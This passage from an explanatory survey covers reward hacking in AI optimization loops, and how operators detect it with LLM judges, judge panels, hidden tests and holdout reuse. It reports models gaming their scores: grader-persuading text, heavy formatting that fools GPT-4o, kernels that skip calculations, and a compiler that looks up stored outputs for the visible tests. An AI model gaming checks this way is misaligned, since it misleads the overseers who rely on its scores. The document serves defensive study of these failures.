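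A held-out Llama judge would still have given some warning. Based on these rates and the judges' acceptance of correct answers, Llama's overall pass rate rose from about 54% before training to about 58% after, and the gap between its pass rate and that of the loop's own judge roughly doubled. But because Llama's pass rate rose, a rule that flags a run only when the held-out score falls would have missed this one.

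Putting the ensemble inside the loop made exploitation worse. When Zhou rewarded the policy for satisfying all three judges, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%, and a Qwen3-14B judge outside the reward accepted 85% of them, up from 56%. Accuracy did not change. A panel is more useful as a monitor than as a reward, and it is no longer held out once an operator optimizes against it.

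A judge can accept wrong answers only as often as the policy gives them, so the gap between pass rate and accuracy cannot exceed one minus accuracy. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the policy answer without working through the problem. When the policy could reason, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap after training was only 0.09. The danger is greatest on tasks near the limit of what the policy can do. The gap can also grow without training. When a judge picked the program it rated highest from a small model's candidates, the gap grew from 0.20 with one candidate per problem to 0.59 with 16, while the chosen programs passed hidden tests hardly more often.

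Training against a better judge can produce stronger deception. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Policies trained against judges that gave a score directly showed the familiar rise and fall in gold score at every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though larger judges delayed the fall. Policies trained against judges that reasoned first kept improving on the gold score to the end of training. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of these policies and found that it consistently avoided the task and wrote text aimed at persuading the grader. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target this strategy did not stop it.

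The trick also worked on GPT-4.1 as the judge in a public benchmark with different questions and a different grading format. On creative writing, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way beat the baseline about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. An operator watching the training score and two held-out judges would have seen all three scores rise. The held-out judges were less independent than they seemed, because the reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's reasoning, and OpenAI made both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1. When the reasoning judges were not trained to imitate that reasoning, the gold judge caught the exploitation. The only visible oddity was that the gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, and reading a few outputs at that point would have revealed the exploitation.

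### Having the judge answer first

Zhou's most effective remedy is to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one. An ordinary judge reads the proposed answer and decides whether it looks right. Even when told to recompute the answer independently and reject when unsure, the judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Requiring it to write its own answer first cut the rate to 1.2%, with the same model and the proposed answer still visible.

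A judge that works out its own answer and accepts only an exact match can pass a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems. This judge solved 93% of them, so its false-positive rate should have been at most 0.07. Even with the instruction to recompute, the rate was ten times higher than that, so the judge cannot have been working independently. An operator can run the same comparison on any judge, given some answers known to be wrong.

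The 0.012 false-acceptance rate comes from a test of only 128 problems and reflects roughly one mistaken acceptance. A stricter version, in which the judge never saw the proposed answer, had about the same rate on the full test of 1,319 problems and still accepted 97% of correct answers. When Zhou used this version as the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs.

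The method needs a judge that can solve the task. A judge that solves 40% of problems has a ceiling of 60%, which gives little protection. On the programming problems, committing first reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 0.38 to 0.23 but raised it for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge from 0.59 to 0.64, because most of the small judge's own solutions were wrong. The math result also somewhat overstates how well the method works, since the judge could solve problems that Zhou had kept the policy from working through. When the policy is itself a frontier model, there may be no judge available that is much better.

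The method also needs answers that can be clearly judged as matching or not. Two good essays on the same topic will not agree word for word, so a judge cannot check an essay by comparing it with one the judge wrote. Zhou suggests that a judge might commit to a rubric or a set of executable tests instead, but has not tried it. The ceiling also assumes that the judge and policy make mistakes independently, which may not be true of related models.

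### How many votes a panel is worth

The assumption that different models make independent errors often fails. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Choosing the best available models as judges therefore tends to produce a group that makes similar errors.

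The cost of this correlation has a standard formula. Suppose n judges each make errors with variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The average of their errors has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Independent judges would have σ²/n, so the panel is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured ρ for nine models from seven families. On RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers, the average correlation was 0.44. That gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9/4.52, or 1.99 votes. Adding judges hardly helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, here about 2.3.

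Kohli found that the best single judge matched or beat the panel's majority vote on every dataset, although identifying that judge requires gold labels. On a language task with 100 human labels per item, the panel was wrong 9.1% of the time when all nine judges agreed, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent voters. Step-by-step reasoning slightly raised the correlation between judges. Mixing model families did little to reduce it, and each of the three most similar pairs consisted of judges from different companies.

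Some evidence supports mixing model families. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labeling for e-commerce, tested 21 judge configurations and found an average correlation between judges of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. The whole panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but it beat every individual judge. These results favor a panel of three to five models from different companies over a larger one. In Kohli's data, five judges provided 90% of the independence of nine.

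These correlations come from ordinary outputs. After a loop has optimized against one judge, the others may be wrong more often, as Zhou's table shows, and the number of effective votes does not measure this increase.

Correlated judges can also cause false stops. Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models and found that each judge overrated models weaker than itself and underrated stronger ones, because it marks a correct answer wrong when it would have answered incorrectly itself. If a loop's output becomes better than what the held-out judge could produce, the judge's score may level off while true quality is still rising, which looks just like the onset of metric exploitation.

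### What disagreement can reveal

Disagreement within a panel seems to offer an alarm that needs no gold labels. If a policy has learned to exploit one judge, that judge's scores should pull away from the rest. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what this can detect. They split each judge's error into a part c that all judges share and a part u that is its own. For J judges with independent u of equal variance,

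variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

The second line does not include the shared error. Suppose there are two panels of four judges. In the first, the judges share no error and each has an individual variance of 1, so their disagreement is 0.75 and their average has an error variance of 0.25. In the second, the shared variance is 1 and the individual variance is 0.1. The second panel looks more certain because its disagreement is only 0.075, a tenth as much, but it is much less accurate because its average has an error variance of about 1.03.

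If three judges all give an answer 8, its quality may be 8, or it may be 6 with all three overrating it by 2. The scores are the same in both cases, so no statistic computed from them alone can distinguish the two. That requires evidence from outside the panel, such as a reference answer, a test or a human rating. Rising disagreement among the judges is a good reason to inspect the outputs, but the outputs still need checking when agreement holds steady.

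Another language model is a weak outside reference on open-ended work. When Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out quality models from different families, the models' scores correlated at 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. An operator could have reached opposite conclusions about a run depending on which model they picked.

Averaging the judges' scores still removes the part of the error specific to each judge. In a test with five small judges choosing among 32 math answers, the full panel overstated the quality of its picks less than single judges did, and its picks were correct about 3 percentage points more often. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat the plain average on quality.

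### Checking a judge before the run

An operator can estimate in advance which of a judge's weaknesses a policy will exploit first. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) collected 14 known kinds of empty or evasive answer that some judges accept as correct. Before training, they calculated each kind's "exposure" by multiplying how often the starting policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the kind with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the right kind in only 6. Exposure also gave a usable estimate of when exploitation would begin, but the judge's overall accuracy did not predict which runs would go wrong.

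This audit works better than the measures Wang tried on school math, but the conditions were favorable. Lyu and colleagues had first trained the policy to produce these answers because it almost never did so naturally, and the audit covers only flaws someone already knows about. It predicts the first exploit but not the exploits that later replace it. The audit could still help choose a held-out judge by finding one that rejects answers the loop's own judge accepts.

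The audit should use fresh material. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a team that tuned its judge until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on 15 code directories. On the full set of 54 repositories, agreement was 51.9%. Because the judge favored certain keywords, the loop had meanwhile begun wrapping every explanation in boilerplate full of them.

### The SimpleQA case

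Formatting alone can do the same, as Su (2026) describes in *When the Judge Gets Played*. In one of 16 runs, Su trained Qwen3-4B on questions from the HotpotQA dataset, with GPT-4o comparing each answer with the reference. Su also tracked the model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions not used in training. It stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then jumped to about 95% over the next few hundred.

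Training did not make the model's answers more accurate. In a sample of 150 answers taken at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer, slightly fewer than before training. (Su doesn't explain why this sample scored so far below the 95% on the training curve.) The answers had gained headings, bullet points, bold text and sections of supposed context. The evaluation used held-out questions but the same judge as training, GPT-4o.

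Grading the same answers five times did not help, because repetition measures a judge's noise, not its bias. The scores differed by less than a percentage point on average. Su also had GPT-4o reformat the other models' answers without changing their content, and their scores rose by 7 to 13 points. Some of that gain may reflect better answers, because a stronger model can correct an answer while rewriting it. The comparison with the reference answers is firmer evidence and needs only a text search.

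Su replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one and has not seen the problem in many runs since. The original failure appeared in one of 16 runs, so Su would need about 46 clean runs to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen.

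## Testing the output on hidden tasks

When a loop writes programs, its operator can run them instead of asking a judge for an opinion. The usual method is to divide the tests into two sets. The loop sees one set, runs it after every change and tries to pass more of it. The operator stores the other set where the loop can't read it and runs it at intervals. If V is the pass rate on the visible tests and H is the pass rate on the hidden ones, the alarm is the gap between them:

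Δ = V − H

The difference between a program's scores on visible and hidden tests is another proxy–gold gap, and both scores are already on the same scale. A program that has only memorized the visible answers will fail the hidden tests. The persuasive writing that misled whole panels of judges doesn't affect whether a program runs correctly.

Hidden tests can still miss a fault. If a program fails on a share f of all cases, then n hidden tests drawn at random will include at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For a fault that affects 5% of cases, ten tests have only a 40% chance of including a failure, and a 95% chance requires 59 tests. Drawing more tests from the same pool as the visible ones doesn't help if the whole pool leaves out something users need. Writing hidden tests that use the program the way its users will takes more work but can reveal faults the pool would miss.

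### Speed that disappears in real use

In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth, Wu and Jiang tested optimized code in realistic use. In KernelBench, an agent tries to speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's operations on a graphics chip. On 43 of these tasks, the agent saw how fast its kernel ran in isolation. The hidden test put the kernel into a full training program and measured how fast the model trained. On ten contest problems from ALE-Bench, the agent saw its score on a few test instances, and the hidden score came from the full set. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each worked on every task for 100 steps, three times in each of five setups.

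A run counted as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the hidden score did not. This rule produced the overall rates given earlier, 73.8% on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench. A single edit can raise only the visible score. For example, a kernel that skips the calculations needed for learning will run faster in isolation but be useless in training, and one tuned to a few input sizes may slow down on others. In the basic setup, the KernelBench rate ranged from 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex to 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Although GPT-5.1-Codex hacked least often, it had the largest average gap between visible and real gains.

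Longer searches made the problem worse, raising the figure from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. The abstract calls this figure the share of reward hacking, while the results section describes it as the difference between the share of tasks that improved on the visible score and the share that really improved. The second measure would be lower than the hacking rate if some tasks improved only on the hidden test, which may be why 57.8% is below the overall 73.8%. On either reading, an operator who ran the hidden test only at step 10 would have missed more than half of the final problem.

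The rule also flags some real improvements. Suppose a kernel accounts for 1% of training time. Making it twice as fast shortens training by 0.5%, and if the measured change has a standard error of 1%, the test will show no gain about 31% of the time. Requiring a minimum gain on the visible score before counting a case would remove some of these false alarms.

### Asking the agent to review itself

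The study also tested whether the agent could detect the problem without hidden tests. In a step called retrospection, the model was given the history of the search, including the code changes and their visible scores, and asked whether the search was exploiting the benchmark. If it answered yes, its warning went into later prompts. The visible score still decided which versions survived. In one setup, the review ran whenever the visible score beat its previous best. In three others, it ran after a fixed share of steps, chosen at random. The table shows the share of runs that counted as hacking.

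| When the agent reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| At random, after 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| At random, after 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| At random, after 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviews triggered by a jump in the score reduced hacking by 19 points on KernelBench but increased it by 21 on ALE-Bench. Reviewing a random 15% of steps helped, while reviewing 10% or 20% did not, for no obvious reason. The ALE-Bench figures also come from only ten problems. The results may differ between the benchmarks because someone reading the code can see that a kernel skips a calculation, but can't easily see that a scheduling method happens to suit a few particular instances.

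This kind of self-review is too unreliable to be the basis for deciding whether a loop should continue. Running the hidden tests, which don't depend on the agent's assessment of its own work, is still reasonable when the score jumps.

### Features that work only on their own

The same four researchers then built *SpecBench*, which measures the gap on whole programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000). Each task has a written specification and, on average, 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones. Each visible test covers one feature. For a database, separate visible tests check that a query can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test may require all three in one query. The specification states that users will combine features, and a reference program passes both sets of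 tests.

Across about 2,000 runs with the coding agents Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, all the models got nearly perfect scores on the visible tests. Their scores on the hidden tests varied widely, and weaker models scored lower.

The gap grew with the size of the task. At the 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, it rose by 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. *SpecBench* attributes this to the number of ways parts of a program can interact, which grows much faster than the number of features. Ten features form 45 pairs, and 100 features form 4,950.

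Sparser testing may explain part of the trend. The shortest group of tasks averaged 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of code, or one test for every 96 lines. The longest group averaged 54 tests for 45,600 lines, or one for every 844. The experiment can't separate the effect of a longer program from that of sparser tests. Length also accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). An operator can reasonably put more effort into hidden tests for a larger program, but can't use its length to work out how large a gap is normal.

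*SpecBench* also compared three rules for choosing which version to develop, none of which used hidden results. AIDE, a tree search, builds on the version with the best visible score and can explore several branches. Linear revises a single version repeatedly and returns the last one. Autoresearch also follows a single line but keeps the version with the best visible score. No rule was reliably safer than the others. With Claude Code, all three left gaps of 43 to 48 points. With Codex, AIDE had the best hidden score and Autoresearch had the largest gap. With OpenCode, AIDE had the largest gap.

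Running more steps did not close the gap. For Codex and Claude Code, the gap started smaller and widened later in the search, and the worst tenth of runs often got worse. Under Autoresearch, the typical gap was flatter but stayed above zero.

One AIDE run shows how selecting on visible tests can discard better work. Codex wrote a genuine C compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. For a later version, Codex ran the visible test programs through the compiler already installed on the machine and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. That version recognized those programs and returned the stored results. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and AIDE chose it over the genuine compiler. Running the hidden tests on both versions would have reversed that choice.

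### Exploitation or unfinished work

*SpecBench* counts every positive gap as reward hacking, but many of these programs may just be unfinished. The researchers' own inspection largely supports this objection. Deliberate exploits were rare, and much more often the parts of a program didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that the code for joining tables had produced.

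A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision strengthens the objection. Its developers had tested it on a standard suite of more than 900 C programs and never on *SpecBench*. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. In almost all of the extra failures, the compiler accepted invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that gave a function too many arguments. The suite used in development contained only valid programs, so the gap came from an omission in the tests, and there is no sign that anyone tried to game them.

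Ordinary bugs also create a gap between visible and hidden scores when the hidden tests are harder. If each feature works 95% of the time and failures are independent, a hidden test that combines three features passes 0.95³, or 86%, of the time, which is a 9-point gap without any exploitation. This can't explain the largest gaps in *SpecBench*, where visible scores were close to 100%, but it matters in a loop whose visible score is still low.

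The direction of the hidden score matters more than the agent's intentions when deciding whether to stop. The gap between the visible and hidden scores can widen during a round that is still worth running, as it did in the invented run. But between the two versions of the C compiler, the visible score rose by 44 points and the hidden score fell by 43, so the operator should restore the earlier version. If the visible score keeps rising while the hidden score stays flat over several checks, the loop has probably passed onset, whatever the cause. Some agents had no gap on the compiler task only because their programs didn't work at all, so a gap of zero isn't reassuring by itself.

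The cause affects what to do next. If the agent lacks information about what users need, harder visible tests may supply it. *SpecBench* tried this while keeping the hidden tests fixed. When the agent could see tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but on the C compiler it rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely moved. Adding visible tests therefore helps with some unfinished programs, but the operator has to write new ones, because a hidden test loses its value once the loop has seen it.

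### When hidden tests add little

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) report a less favorable result for hidden tests in *EVILGENIE*. They gave Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI 154 hard contest problems and made cheating easy: the agent could read and edit the test cases, their answers and the script that ran them, all of which were in its folder. They used a random 30% of each problem's cases, up to a maximum of ten, as hidden tests. They also checked for edits to the test files, had language models read the final programs, and reviewed the flagged cases by hand.

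Fourteen submissions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven were reward hacks, such as programs with hard-coded answers. Three others, which the researchers counted separately as heuristic solutions, used shortcuts that did not solve the problem in general. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or overlooked an unusual case. Each of those four failed only one hidden test, so a rule that flagged only submissions with two or more failures would have cleared them, though it might have missed some reward hacks too.

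The hidden tests also missed three of Claude Code's shortcuts, which passed every visible and hidden test because the available cases didn't cover the problem well. Claude Code also hard-coded answers in some programs that still failed visible tests. A check limited to programs with perfect visible scores would miss these.

A model judge did better on clear cases. Given only the problem and the final program, GPT-5 caught every known hack on problems with sound tests and wrongly flagged one program. On nine ambiguous problems, where the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions, it missed two hacks and wrongly flagged two programs. The dataset for comparing judges contained only 12 hacks. The researchers only spot-checked programs that no method had flagged, so these counts would omit any hack that both the methods and the spot checks missed.

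The difference from *SpecBench* comes partly from the tasks. In EvilGenie, the hidden tests came from the same pool as the visible ones, so they could expose memorized answers but not failures in behavior that no test in the pool covered. The programs were also solutions to self-contained contest problems, and a model can read such programs in full. Gabor and colleagues cite another benchmark on which judges did much worse with changes to large software projects than with contest problems. To find the fault in the *SpecBench* database, a judge would have to notice that two parts of a large program don't share information.

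The two benchmarks also define reward hacking differently. EvilGenie counts only attempts to get around the tests, so an honest program that fails hidden tests is wrong but not hacking, whereas SpecBench counts the failure itself. The lookup-table compiler is hacking under both definitions, and the database with disconnected parts only under SpecBench's. Hard-coding was rare on EvilGenie's well-specified problems, at 0.7% of Codex's submissions and 2.1% of Claude Code's, so a few honest failures made up a large share of the programs that the hidden tests flagged. An operator needs the hidden score to decide whether to continue a run, but a person or a model has to read the code to find out whether the agent cheated.

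### Hidden checks in working loops

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The main run tried about 2,500 designs and ranked them by a weighted error on validation data. Between runs, the researchers compared hidden scores with optimized ones. They advise starting with a small run, checking measures that AlphaEvolve doesn't optimize, and finding out why those measures lag behind the optimized score before starting a larger run.

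The search produced a real improvement on the hidden data, but a smaller one than the validation scores had suggested. Test error was 3.53% for the kind of probe the search started from and 2.53% for the final design. The researchers believe a large early drop in validation error came from luck, since some random starting points happen to do well on the chosen measure. They reduced this noise by training each design from several starting points.

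The search did not score its designs on jailbreaks, which are prompts disguised to get past a model's safeguards. On a hidden set of known jailbreaks, the original kind of probe missed 2.4% of attacks, an early AlphaEvolve design missed 42.3%, and the final one missed 11.3%. Both new designs still had a lower overall test error than the original, so the average did not show that they missed more jailbreaks. An operator with several hidden sets should therefore check each one as well as the average.

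Hidden data can't correct a faulty scorer. When the team used AlphaEvolve to write jailbreak prompts, it sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers, and the scorer counted a missing response as a success. The scorer would have made the same mistake on fresh prompts. The team reduced the problem by changing the scorer to count a missing response as a failure.

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide to using AlphaEvolve, recommends validating the winning programs on held-out data after the experiment. This can stop a user from adopting a bad program, but it can't recover the computing time used after the exploitation began. The guide also lists checks that take little computation and can run on every candidate. The operator can keep the scoring code in a file the model can't see, confirm that the model hasn't changed code outside the section it may edit, and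 run each program twice on the same input to compare the results. A program that finishes within microseconds probably has a hard-coded answer.

A hidden benchmark can also help choose among finished methods. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents at Anthropic that searched for ways to train misbehavior, such as deception, out of small models. The agents knew which benchmarks counted toward their score but could not see the test questions. For each benchmark, the system calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

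(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

It then took the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero.

For each type of misbehavior, the researchers kept one extra benchmark, with different material, under an account that the agents couldn't read. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark for all ten types. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize, so much of the protection came from broadening the visible score.

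Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods. Their final test was Petri, an audit they had not used for selection, in which another model holds conversations designed to provoke the misbehavior. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every type of misbehavior and conversation length.

The evidence of cheating came from the agents' logs rather than the hidden benchmark. A monitor that read the logs found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. A hidden benchmark can show whether such a method works, but the resubmission is visible only in the log.

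The same project shows how a small test can miss a real loss of ability. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced general ability, but with 200 to 300 questions per test, the check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, yet every method passed. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten scores would fall by chance about once in 1,000 times. Looking at the ten results together would therefore have exposed the decline.

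Srikanth and colleagues used hidden results during and after the AIDE² run. Across three such runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a private grade had beaten the incumbent on the score visible to the agents. A loop without the private grade could have accepted them. Some probably did well on the visible score by chance, though others may have been good rewrites that happened to do poorly on the private one.

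The fall in reward hacking from 55% to 32%, mentioned earlier, was measured after the run on 38 pairings of a kernel with a training program. Kernel tasks had played no part in selection. A pairing counted as hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but then crashed in training or kept less than half of its speedup. The count fell from 21 pairings to 15 (39%) with the version accepted at step 47, and to 12 with the final version. If the pairings were independent, a difference at least as large as that between 21 and 12 would arise by chance about 4% of the time. A human-engineered agent also scored 39%, three pairings worse than the final version, but that difference is too small to show which is better.

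Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which rewrites reduced the hacking. The loop had added text to every prompt for writing code, reminding the model that private data would decide its score and telling it to prefer solutions that generalize. This text may have reduced the hacking, and an operator could easily test that by running the same agent with and without it.

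## How repeated checking wears out a held-out test

A hidden test gives a fair estimate of a program's quality only if it played no part in choosing that program. Loops tend to break this condition in two ways. They keep the best of many noisy scores, which can make a run look as though it has exploited its metric when it hasn't. If they also use hidden results to accept or reject changes, they slowly adapt to the particular items in the hidden test. The hidden score then rises with the visible one, so the gap between them stays small and an alarm based on that gap may not go off.

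### The best of many equal candidates

Suppose a loop writes 100 programs, each of which would pass 70% of all possible tests, and scores them on the same 200 visible tests. Each measured pass rate has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 3.2 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top program will score about 78%. This looks like an eight-point gain, but the program's true pass rate is still 70%.

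The winner would score 78% again on the same 200 tests, but about 70%, give or take 3.2 points, on 200 fresh ones. This overestimate grows slowly with the number of candidates, reaching about 12 points for 10,000, and using four times as many tests halves it. It is also smaller when the candidates resemble each other. Two unrelated programs that each pass 70% of tests disagree on 42% of them. If successive rewrites disagree on only 10%, the winner of 100 scores about four points too high.

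When the candidates differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. The formula given earlier for a noisy proxy gives that share. If the standard deviation is 2 points for true pass rates and 3.2 points for the noise, only 28% of the lead is real. Hu and Tang measured this share in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, and found that it ranged from 1% to 51% with 16 test items.

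They also tested GEPA, a tool that rewrites a model's instructions after studying its failures and returns the version with the best validation score. With 16 validation items, the validation scores showed a gain of 38.8 points on a question-classification task, but the real gain was 19.2. On sorting banking queries, they showed a gain of 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. With 256 items, the validation and real gains differed by at most three points. However, GEPA did not find better instructions with the larger set, because scoring each candidate took more evaluations and the tool could try only about a tenth as many. A small test can therefore be a reasonable way to guide a search, as long as nobody uses its scores to measure progress.

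A separate check on fresh items takes few extra evaluations. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used, which added a tenth to the number of evaluations. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many real gains, and detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items.

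*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller procedure for a finished search. The operator freezes a shortlist of candidates, sets aside a separate pool of test items, and splits the pool at random many times. Each split is used to weight the candidates by their scores on one part and evaluate them on the other, and the results are then averaged across splits. In the main experiments, a candidate ten points ahead of another received only about 11% more weight, so the result is close to an average over the shortlist and may understate a clear winner's performance.

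An incumbent whose score was inflated by luck can also block later improvements. If its true pass rate is 70% but its recorded score is 78%, a candidate with a true rate of 75% will usually lose to it. Recorded scores then plateau as if real improvement had ended, and an operator may stop the run too early. Consistent with this, Hu and Tang found that with 16 test items, gains over a previously selected incumbent were overstated by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 in a model that ignores the incumbent's luck. They did not isolate the cause, and drawing new test items every round did not improve the final result in the one setting where they tried it.

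### Choosing among whole runs

Luck also matters when an operator keeps the best of several runs, or compares two loops using one run of each. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three evolutionary search methods on five optimization tasks, with GPT-5 mini proposing the changes. Each method had 40 independent runs of 200 iterations per task. They used the logs to calculate the expected best score for any number of runs stopped at any iteration.

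The ranking of the methods depended on the number of runs. On Cloudcast, a task about planning data transfers, EvoX had the lowest expected score for a single run and the highest for the best of 40. The best number of iterations per run also varied by method. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, a scheduling task, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. A stopping point learned from one method may therefore be far from the best one for another, and the study offers no way to predict the best one without running the full grid.

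Keeping the maximum over many runs also finds rare exploits. On a task about scheduling database transactions, AdaEvolve's best program scored more than four times as high as any other method's best. It had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the scorer never checked that the schedule was complete. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found this exploit, so three runs would have had about a 15% chance of including it. If both reached the top score, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which is below the single-run averages of about 4,250 for the other two methods. In that case, AdaEvolve's apparent lead on a single run came from the exploit.

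New transactions would not have exposed this program, because the same scorer would have accepted the same trick. A follow-up, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), added a check for completeness. The check went through each run in order and re-executed a program only if its score would beat the best valid one so far, which took about six re-executions per run instead of 200. AdaEvolve's best score was 5.06 times that of programs sampled independently for the same number of tokens before the check, and 1.02 times afterward.

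### What each accept or reject reveals

Suppose the loop keeps a change only if it improves the hidden score. The agent never sees the hidden tests, but each accept or reject decision gives it one bit of information about them. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) bounds the resulting overfitting by counting the programs that those bits could lead to.

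If we fix the loop's random choices in advance, each proposal depends only on the answers so far. The first proposal does not depend on the hidden tests. There are two possible second proposals, one for each answer to the first, and four possible third proposals. Over T checks, there are fewer than 2^T different programs the loop could submit, and in principle someone could list them all before drawing the hidden tests.

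For any one program on that list, Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at most 2e^(−2nε²) that its pass rate on n random tests is more than ε away from its true pass rate. The probability that this happens for at least one program on the list is at most 2^T times as large. Setting that total equal to δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds for every submitted program at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

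error ≤ √((T ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

The table shows the bound for δ = 0.05. The last column is for a loop that receives the exact number of hidden tests each program passed, so each answer has n + 1 possible values instead of two.

| Hidden tests | One program, no feedback | 100 yes/no answers | 100 exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

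With 1,000 hidden tests and 100 yes/no answers, the hidden score could be wrong by up to 19 percentage points. This is a worst case, but an attack can get close to it. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a contestant who submits random answers to a set of yes/no questions, keeps the submissions that score better than chance, and combines them by majority vote. With 100 submissions on 1,000 questions, the combined answers would score about 57% on the test. Adding the rejected submissions with their answers reversed would raise this to about 60%, but the combined answers would still be right only half the time on any other questions.

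The bound is tighter when acceptances are rare, because fewer histories are possible. If the AIDE² run had been limited in advance to at most seven acceptances, its 99 rewrites would have had about 16 billion possible histories instead of 2^99. For 1,000 hidden tests, the bound would fall from 0.19 to 0.12.

An operator might instead divide the hidden tests into blocks and use a new block for each check, but this gives a weaker guarantee. With 2,000 tests and ten checks, reusing the whole set with yes/no answers gives a bound of 0.05, while ten fresh blocks of 200 give 0.12. Reuse keeps this advantage only if the yes/no answers are the only information released about the hidden tests. An operator who looks at hidden scores and then edits the agent's instructions also passes on information, which the 0.05 bound doesn't account for.

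### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues also designed Thresholdout, a procedure that can return numerical scores while revealing little about the hidden set. It needs a second set that the analyst can examine freely, such as a loop's visible tests. It also needs a threshold for how far the scores on the two sets may differ, a noise level, and a budget B for how many times the difference may exceed that threshold.

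1. Add random noise to the threshold.
2. When a program arrives, calculate its average score on both sets.
3. Compare the difference with the noisy threshold, plus some new noise for this program.
4. If the difference is smaller, return the visible score. The loop learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
5. If the difference is larger, return the hidden score with noise added, deduct one from the budget, and draw new noise for the threshold.
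6. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

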